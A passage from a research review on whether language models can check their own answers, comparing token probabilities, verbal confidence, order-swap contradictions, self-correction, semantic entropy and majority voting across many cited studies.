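A later experiment weakens the case that the second-order signal reflects knowledge of the truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The token-level score was the probability of the chosen option's letter, rescaled using a separate set of questions.

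In four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 0.51–0.68 for verbal confidence. Across all the models and conditions tested, verbal confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

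Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Similarly, in Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations after the answer predicted the model's later choice (an AUROC of about 0.94) better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (about 0.66).

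This is the best evidence for relying on token probabilities. It also suggests that Gemma's ratings predicted its verdicts on trivia much better than its token probabilities did because ratings and verdicts both reflect how likely the model is to stand by an answer. That likelihood is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, though every model withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones.

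The advantage of token probabilities did not hold for reasoning models. Kumaran could compute both scores for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. After a long chain of thought, the probability of the final answer likely captures only a small part of the model's uncertainty. The case for token probabilities is therefore weaker for current models that reason by default, and developers often can't see those models' token probabilities.

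### Contradictions and token probabilities compared

Nobody appears to have compared a listed-ordering check with token-level confidence on the same items. Lehmann and colleagues could have made a similar comparison with their data, but they used token probabilities only to choose among a model's numerical answers. A direct test would be simple. Researchers could collect pairwise claims with their token probabilities, have the model write the list in a fresh conversation, and use each method to flag the same number of claims. The better method would flag more wrong claims.

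Cohen and colleagues' cross-examination of GPT-3 did better than a threshold on token probabilities, but it used several rounds of questions and no list. The closest newer evidence comes from models that compare the same two texts in both orders.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which of two passages better answered a search query. Swapping the order of the passages changed the choice for 24–45% of pairs, depending on the model and the queries. In about three-quarters of these contradictions, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 both times, so the swap revealed a problem that was not visible in the probability of either answer alone.

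When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it agreed with human graders 85–93% of the time. It made the right choice in both orders on only 50–61% of all pairs. Keeping only the consistent choices raised agreement but meant setting aside a quarter to nearly half of the pairs, probably the harder ones. Swapping the order also couldn't catch the 4–10% of pairs on which the model preferred the worse passage both times.

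Average confidence doesn't show how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability because its average was almost the same for right and wrong choices. With Gemma, for example, the averages were 0.979 and 0.963 on one set of queries. But if every right choice had a confidence of 0.979 and every wrong one 0.963, the AUROC would be 1.

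In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did measure ranking, using human preferences between chatbot responses. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, token probabilities obtained by showing the responses in only one order had an AUROC of 0.66–0.73, while verbal confidence was no better than guessing, at 0.48–0.50. Token probabilities therefore contain some information about whether a judgment is correct, even in a small model.

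The researchers also combined the two approaches. If $p_1$ is the probability that the judge prefers response A in the original order and $p_2$ the probability that it prefers A after the swap, their method takes the average $\bar{p} = (p_1 + p_2)/2$ and computes the uncertainty as

$$s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right].$$

This is largest when $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.98 in one order but only 0.04 in the other. Each answer looks certain, but the average is 0.51, so the combined score indicates nearly maximum uncertainty. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.56, the judge picks A both times, but the average of 0.77 still indicates some uncertainty. A check that records only whether the two choices agree would treat this case the same as one with probabilities 0.98 and 0.97.

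The combined score had a higher AUROC than simple agreement between the two orders for every judge and set of preferences in the main comparison, and it usually beat token probabilities from a single order. It needs two answers per pair, as simple agreement does. These results concern position bias, so they don't show whether probabilities would also improve a listed-ordering check. But they suggest that someone who can see the probabilities should use them alongside the contradictions.

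Contradictions may also indicate when token probabilities are too unreliable to use. *Who can we trust?* (2026) ranks summaries by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength based on its pairwise comparisons. One version uses only the judge's choices, and the other uses the probabilities behind them. The choices alone generally worked better for judges with more circular triads. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, for example, the average correlation with human rankings was 0.36 for the choices and 0.33 for the probabilities. The pattern had exceptions, so the number of circular triads is only a rough guide.

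## The case that models cannot reliably check themselves

When Gemma rechecked its trivia answers, it marked most of the wrong ones as correct. Sceptics think this is the normal result of a self-check, because the same model, with the same information and tendencies, produces and checks the answer. A review can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because asking a model to look for problems suggests that there are some.

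Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and a review repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its correct ones. Its accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,b.$$

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a review that corrects 30% of its wrong answers raises accuracy by 3 percentage points. The gain disappears if the review also makes about 3.3% of the correct answers wrong. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more correct answers that a review could change, so its reviews have less to gain and more to lose.

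### Reviews without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was correct. In the other, which they called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

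| Model and questions | First answer | After one review, no key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, questions combining several facts | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0 | 49.0 | 59.0 |

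Using the answer key prevents correct answers from being changed, so accuracy in the last column cannot fall. Repeated guessing also raises accuracy, especially on the commonsense questions, which are multiple-choice.

GPT-3.5's accuracy probably fell so far on those questions because the wrong options often look relevant, and a prompt to find problems can push the model towards one of them. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy on mathematics fell from 62% to between 43.5% and 58%, depending on how the prompt was worded. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91%, a difference of one question in 200. For the stronger models of 2023, there is better evidence that reviews didn't help than that they did much harm.

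Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported success. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Another had included useful instructions only in the review prompt. When the researchers moved these instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on that study's writing task before review and 75.1% after it. A third method had copies of a model debate each other. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics questions, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. As with Xie's reflexive prompting, the benefit seems to come from having several answers.

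### Finding errors and fixing them

Tyen and colleagues asked which part of self-correction fails. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing nested brackets. People with no special expertise marked the first faulty step in four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it in the bracket task. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of cases. GPT-4 was checking PaLM 2's work, so a tendency to trust its own answers can't explain the result.

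When the models judged every step separately, they reported more mistakes in chains that contained none. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will reject 46% of sound 12-step chains.

The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each error and had it rewrite its reasoning from there. This repaired 18–44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5–22% when it restarted from a random step. However, some chains had reached the correct answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting these spoiled up to 11% of the correct answers in a task. Even perfect information about where the errors are can therefore lower the accuracy of a model that is nearly always right. On object tracking, the model repaired 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the correct ones. The researchers calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy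 of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

### Puzzles with a reliable checker

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. To check a coloured map, for example, one only has to confirm that the colours on either side of each border differ. This is a common reason for optimism about self-checks, but Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that the advantage extends to language models, which may be recalling similar text instead of carrying out the check.

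The researchers gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The fourth kind is the same planning problem disguised with unfamiliar names. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also ran the test with a program that is always right judging the solutions instead of GPT-4.

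| Problems solved (%) | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, says only "wrong" | Program checks 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question again, but it did about as well as when it was told that its earlier attempts had failed. Most of the gain therefore came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to recognise a good one.

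In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct graph colourings (4%) and 7% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were practically worthless. Its overall accuracy was 72%, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76%.

A program that compares a model's pairwise claims with the ordering the model lists is also always right, but only about whether the two agree. Because both come from the model, the program can't replace the kind of checker that Stechly and colleagues recommend, which tests a solution against the rules of the problem.

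### What later models changed

Reasoning models are much better at finding errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the error-location test with OpenAI's o3 and several open models. Accuracy rose from 17% for GPT-4 to 89% for o3 on the bracket task, from 44% to 91% on arithmetic and from 35% to 64% on word sorting. These GPT-4 figures come from the simplest prompt, which asked for the number of the faulty step without any reasoning. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it scored 91% on object tracking, close to o3's 92%.

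A fairer comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-30B. The reasoning version located 51% of errors in word sorting, while the ordinary version located 3%. On brackets, they located 38% and 15% respectively, but on arithmetic and object tracking they were almost equal.

Von Recum and colleagues planted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text in the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models. The models continued from each altered chain eight times, and in most cases the majority of continuations still reached the correct answer. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and models did worse when a paraphrase removed such expressions of doubt. Some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Every model had already solved every problem in the test, so the results are evidence that models can recover when they know how to solve a problem,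 but not that they can find an error caused by something they don't know.

A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases while a planted error remained in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Someone checking the written reasoning for contradictions might therefore reject a correct answer.

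Some newer studies report that models can improve their answers by reviewing them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found gains over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks whose requirements are easy to verify, though some stronger models gained little. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 74.0% to 78.3% on a test of inferring causes from correlations. However, a revised response may score higher only because a program can now extract an answer from it. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates this effect from real changes in the answer.

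Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's results as a paradox in which weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors because stronger models make deeper ones. The evidence is thin, since Li's figure for DeepSeek-Chat is based on only 30 errors.

### The self-correction blind spot

If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a language model will usually object. If the same statement appears as the model's own answer, the model may leave it uncorrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

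$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the correct answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the correct answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to real mistakes in mathematical solutions.

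These results count against the simplest version of the sceptical argument. A model that corrects the user's error has the knowledge it needs, so it must be failing to use that knowledge on its own text. However, Tsui had planted these errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed many of the rest because they lacked the knowledge, as sceptics would predict.

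The two conditions also differ in whether the model continues an answer it has already begun or starts a new reply. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely a model corrects itself unprompted, which may differ from how rarely it does so when asked to review its work. Song expected fresh sessions to help, partly because they present the model's work as outside input, but did not measure the blind spot directly.

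Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the example answers commonly used to train non-reasoning models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

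### Errors of omission

Some errors are hard to find because the text shows no sign of them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took sound explanations of moral judgements about everyday scenes, each shown in a picture with a short description, and introduced one of three flaws. They created omissions by removing a step that the judgement depended on and rewording the text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by reversing a statement so that it conflicted with another, and hallucinations by adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

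Omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. In a study of 800 participants, 39% of those who saw an omission reported an error, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for hallucinations. About 16% reported an error in a sound explanation. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions.

The researchers then asked for five separate verdicts on each of 50 explanations per type of flaw. The checker caught every contradiction all five times, but it caught only 42% of the omissions even once. Each call caught 28.4% of the omissions on average. If the misses had been independent across calls, five calls would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once. The checker was evidently missing the same ones each time, so repeating the check helped little.

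Changing the question helped more. The checker caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about factual or logical errors, and 79% when the prompt defined the three types of flaw. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. When told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

Park and colleagues also report that omissions were the most common flaw in explanations that models wrote without any tampering. They put the rate at 56–68% of explanations, but the true rate is unclear because a smaller test found flaws of any type in only 19–26% of GPT-5.2's explanations. That is close to the false-alarm rate, so many of the flagged explanations may have been sound.

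A check that looks only for contradictions will miss most omissions, because a missing statement can't conflict with anything. Suppose a model explains that the Krka is longer than the Breg because it has more tributaries, but never mentions either length. The explanation then contains no lengths for a later answer to contradict. An ordered list is less vulnerable because a program can report any missing names. Asking for both lengths in the explanation also helps, since a missing number is easy to see. But most arguments have no agreed list of required parts, so a missing premise can go unnoticed.

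### Disagreement between writing and judging

A self-check is hard to interpret if the model applies one standard when it writes and another when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how well the two agree in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. In each of their 12 tests, a model produced something with a stated property and then judged its own output. They rescaled the agreement rate so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, which turns 70% agreement on a yes-or-no test into 0.4.

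Agreement was high (0.89) when models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test described earlier. In another test, models gave a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judged the result. Agreement was −0.08, no better than chance, which again suggests that models have trouble with missing steps.

The researchers found that models with higher agreement were more likely to repeat known clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions, an increase of 0.1 in the agreement score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma.

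The finding is weaker than it sounds because it depends on differences between only ten models (p = 0.036) and shrinks substantially without the test of incomplete reasoning. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept (p = 0.66). The study also can't fully separate consistency from a model's tendency to approve its own work. A model that approves everything it writes will score well on many of the tests, but it would presumably approve its mistakes too.

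These tests compare a model's output with its own evaluation of that output, so they provide only indirect evidence about contradictions between factual claims. But they are a reason not to choose a model for medical work just because it rarely contradicts itself.

### Training models to verify

The best reply to the sceptics is that developers have mostly trained models to solve problems, but can also train them to check answers, which is a separate skill. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

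They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The second copy received equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps. The first three rows of the table show how often each model correctly judged solutions by another model, and the last two show its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

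| Accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, no extra training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Judging, trained to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Judging, trained to judge | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Solving, trained to solve | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, trained to judge | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |

Training the models to judge solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. It also made their solutions shorter, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions, but that learning to judge does teach it to solve. The first claim fits the two smaller models better than the largest, whose judgement improved almost as much from training to solve (4.4 points) as from training to judge (5.0).

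When the researchers planted mistakes in partly finished solutions, the models trained to judge recovered more often than the others. The researchers also tested adding the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own solutions to a majority vote. Before the model was trained to judge, this lowered accuracy on one of four problem sets by 3.6 points. After that training, it raised accuracy on three sets and left the fourth unchanged. Alternating between training to solve and training to judge gave higher average accuracy than training only to solve, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes.

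Even after training, about a third of the verdicts were wrong, and the study covers only small models and mathematics. The training also requires an answer key, so the model gets outside help before it has to check answers alone. Researchers could train a model the same way on river lengths or birth dates, but checking those answers requires knowing the facts, which practice at judging answers may not teach. The researchers also discarded every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, since these were usually beyond its ability. The best evidence for the method therefore comes from problems the model can sometimes solve, while sceptics worry most about the ones it can't.

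## Whether wrong answers scatter or repeat

Comparing a model's answers can reveal an error only if the answers differ. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 pairs, the check caught 90% of wrong claims when the errors were independent, but only 60% when the claims and the list shared more errors. Much of the dispute over self-checks is therefore about how often models repeat their mistakes.

### Majority voting and semantic entropy

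Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting for language models in 2022. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), they assumed that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers.

Suppose a model gives the length of the Krka ten times. Four answers are 73 km, which is correct, and the others are 58, 65, 76, 81, 94 and 120 km. The vote picks 73 km, although most of the answers are wrong. If all six wrong answers are 76 km instead, the vote picks 76 km. The model is right 40% of the time in both cases, but the vote fails in the second because the wrong answers agree.

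A pairwise claim has only one wrong answer, so its errors can't scatter in this way. Voting on it helps only if the model is right more than half the time. With nine independent samples, the majority is right 73% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but 27% if that chance is 40%. This is another reason to ask for lengths or dates as well as comparisons.

Semantic entropy measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it as an error detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A program draws several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

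$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote 'Ode to a Nightingale'?" ten times, naming Shelley four times, Keats three times, Byron twice and Wordsworth once. The vote picks Shelley instead of Keats, the correct answer. The entropy is 1.28, well above the 0 of complete agreement, so the answer looks doubtful. If the model names Shelley all ten times, however, the entropy is 0, the same as if it had named Keats all ten times.

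Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, these occur when a model answers without enough knowledge, so its answers may change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception, however, has a definite answer to repeat. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. Such a gate could stop a guess about a drug but would miss a mistake the model had firmly learned.

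### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as repeated only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. This strict test excludes many errors that hardly vary. If each new answer had a 95% chance of repeating the error, all 15 would do so less than half the time.

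On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The Qwen2.5 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama models had 1 to 70 billion.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for repeated ones. The table gives averages over four models and both sets of questions.

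| Method (average AUROC) | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how the errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement, so it couldn't detect them. Its score falls slightly below 0.5 because a model's correct answers sometimes vary across samples, which makes them look more doubtful than its repeated errors.

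In the other rows, token probabilities were only a little better than guessing, so relying on them has much the same problem as relying on sample agreement. The model's own judgement did somewhat better, and the probe did better still, so the activations contain some information about these errors that neither the samples nor the token probabilities reveal.

The researchers added a second model because different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same one. They did not ask the second model for its opinion. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on its activations. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the error scores from the two probes, the combined score is

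$$(1-\lambda)s_1 + \lambda s_2,$$

where the researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of answers.

For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on the science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 with its own probe, 0.845 after adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.879 after adding the 70-billion-parameter one. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best weight for its probe was 1, which means ignoring the smaller model's probe. Much of the benefit of a large second model may therefore come from its greater knowledge. But even a small second model helped, which suggests that it is also useful for the two models to have different weaknesses. The method requires access to both models' activations and answers already marked right or wrong.

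### The same model with reasoning on and off

Tan and colleagues tested models that don't reason at length before answering. To see what reasoning does to errors, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size, training data and much else.

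Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each in both modes, and four other models on 1,171 problems, drawing eight answers per problem from each model in each mode tested. This gave 74,944 answers, half of them from the two Qwen3 models. Three of the five problem sets contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions.

To measure whether wrong answers repeat, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Suppose a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are answer $a$. Of the $n(n-1)$ ways to draw one wrong answer and then another, $n_a(n_a-1)$ produce $a$ both times. Adding these up over all the different wrong answers gives

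$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_a n_a(n_a-1).$$

The index is the fraction of pairs of wrong answers that match. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4. It is 1 if all the wrong answers match and 0 if they all differ. Althoubi averaged it over problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Collision index | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
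|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

With reasoning on, the index was higher in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Wrong answers repeated often even without reasoning. If a model chose at random among the three wrong options on GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers would match a third of the time, but Qwen3's matched more than 60% of the time.

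Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong may have been harder and had a tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

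If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that all ten would show a rise would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from only two models answering the same problems, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The consistent direction is still good evidence that reasoning makes these models' errors more alike.

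### Why voting still worked

Voting removed at least as large a share of errors for reasoning models as for the others, even though reasoning models repeat their wrong answers more, which should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of taking one removed 25% of errors in both groups. Average accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for the four models with reasoning, compared with 3.5 points for the four without, because the reasoning models were already about 96% accurate and had much less room to improve. On the other four problem sets, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

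Althoubi explains this by looking at problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were correct, since on the rest the vote almost always gives the right answer, however the errors are spread. Turning reasoning on made voting less likely to give the right answer on these problems, but it also reduced their share of all problems from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

When at least one answer was correct but most were wrong, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for other models. This is some direct evidence that voting is less likely to recover a correct answer from mostly wrong ones with reasoning models, but the difference could be due to chance.

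Sample agreement also remained a good guide to which answers were correct, although repeated errors limit what it can detect. With reasoning on, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other sets combined, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 with reasoning off.

Confidence scores did not improve the votes. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers that looked more reliable, with eight models and five problem sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than counting every answer equally. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the unweighted vote 98.5% of the time, and when it picked a different one, it was right 56% of the time.

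A higher log-probability could count in favor of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi trained a classifier to predict correctness from six signals, including the answer's log-probability and sample agreement. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer before the model states it, so the probability shows how firmly the model has committed to it. This fits the earlier finding that verbal confidence often predicted correctness better than token probabilities in reasoning models.

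The reversal is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it first appears. A weight in such a classifier shows what a signal adds beyond the others, so a negative weight doesn't mean that log-probability alone predicts errors. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379). Each weight also comes from a single fit, with no uncertainty estimate.

### Confident agreement and shuffled options

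On hard questions, models can often repeat the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They collected 50 answers to each question, using graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and problems from the mathematics competition AIME. Accuracy tended to rise with agreement for every model and question type, but the correlations were modest, at 0.20–0.59.

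On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with similar overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement on 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Anyone who accepted answers because the samples agreed would therefore have accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

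The participants wrote their own prompts, and several of them usually tested each question. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested the question, so rewording the prompt often didn't help. Some of these cases may not be model errors, because Ding found that a few questions seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

These models answered without a separate reasoning stage, but a smaller test of newer Claude models, which reason internally, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 20%.

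Changing the order of the options reduced the agreement between answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. With only 48 questions, these drops could be due to chance. But GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

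A model can therefore give the same letter 50 times partly because of the option's position. Drawing another 50 answers with the options in the same order won't reveal this, but changing the order may. The same applies to position bias in pairwise claims. The main advantage of a listed ordering over more samples is that an error that repeats across samples can still produce a contradiction when the question changes.

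### Errors that survive a changed question

Many errors also persist when the question is altered. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than judging other answers. The researchers altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text. They made three variants for each type of change and compared the models' answers to the variants with their answer to the original question.

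Agreement within each group of answers was scored from 0 to 1, and 0.8 or more counted as high. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) came from groups with high agreement. A filter that accepts answers with high agreement would therefore have missed most of the errors.

Groups with high agreement produced 90% of all answers, and 5.8% of those answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the answers with low agreement. Accepting only the answers with high agreement would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Looking up the other 10% would have found 40% of the errors.

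Zhang and colleagues present two further results as evidence that the errors are deeply fixed, but both seem to follow from how they measured agreement. One is that the share of consistently wrong answers barely changes as the agreement threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, however, a three-to-one split scores only 0.59, so every threshold in that range requires all four answers to match.

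They also report that 942 of the high-agreement errors (77.7%) had identical answers in every variant. This is exactly the number of high-agreement errors on multiple-choice questions, and the remaining 271 match the number from the set that asks for free-form calculations. The figure therefore seems to reflect the question format, since high agreement on a multiple-choice question already means that the answers are identical.

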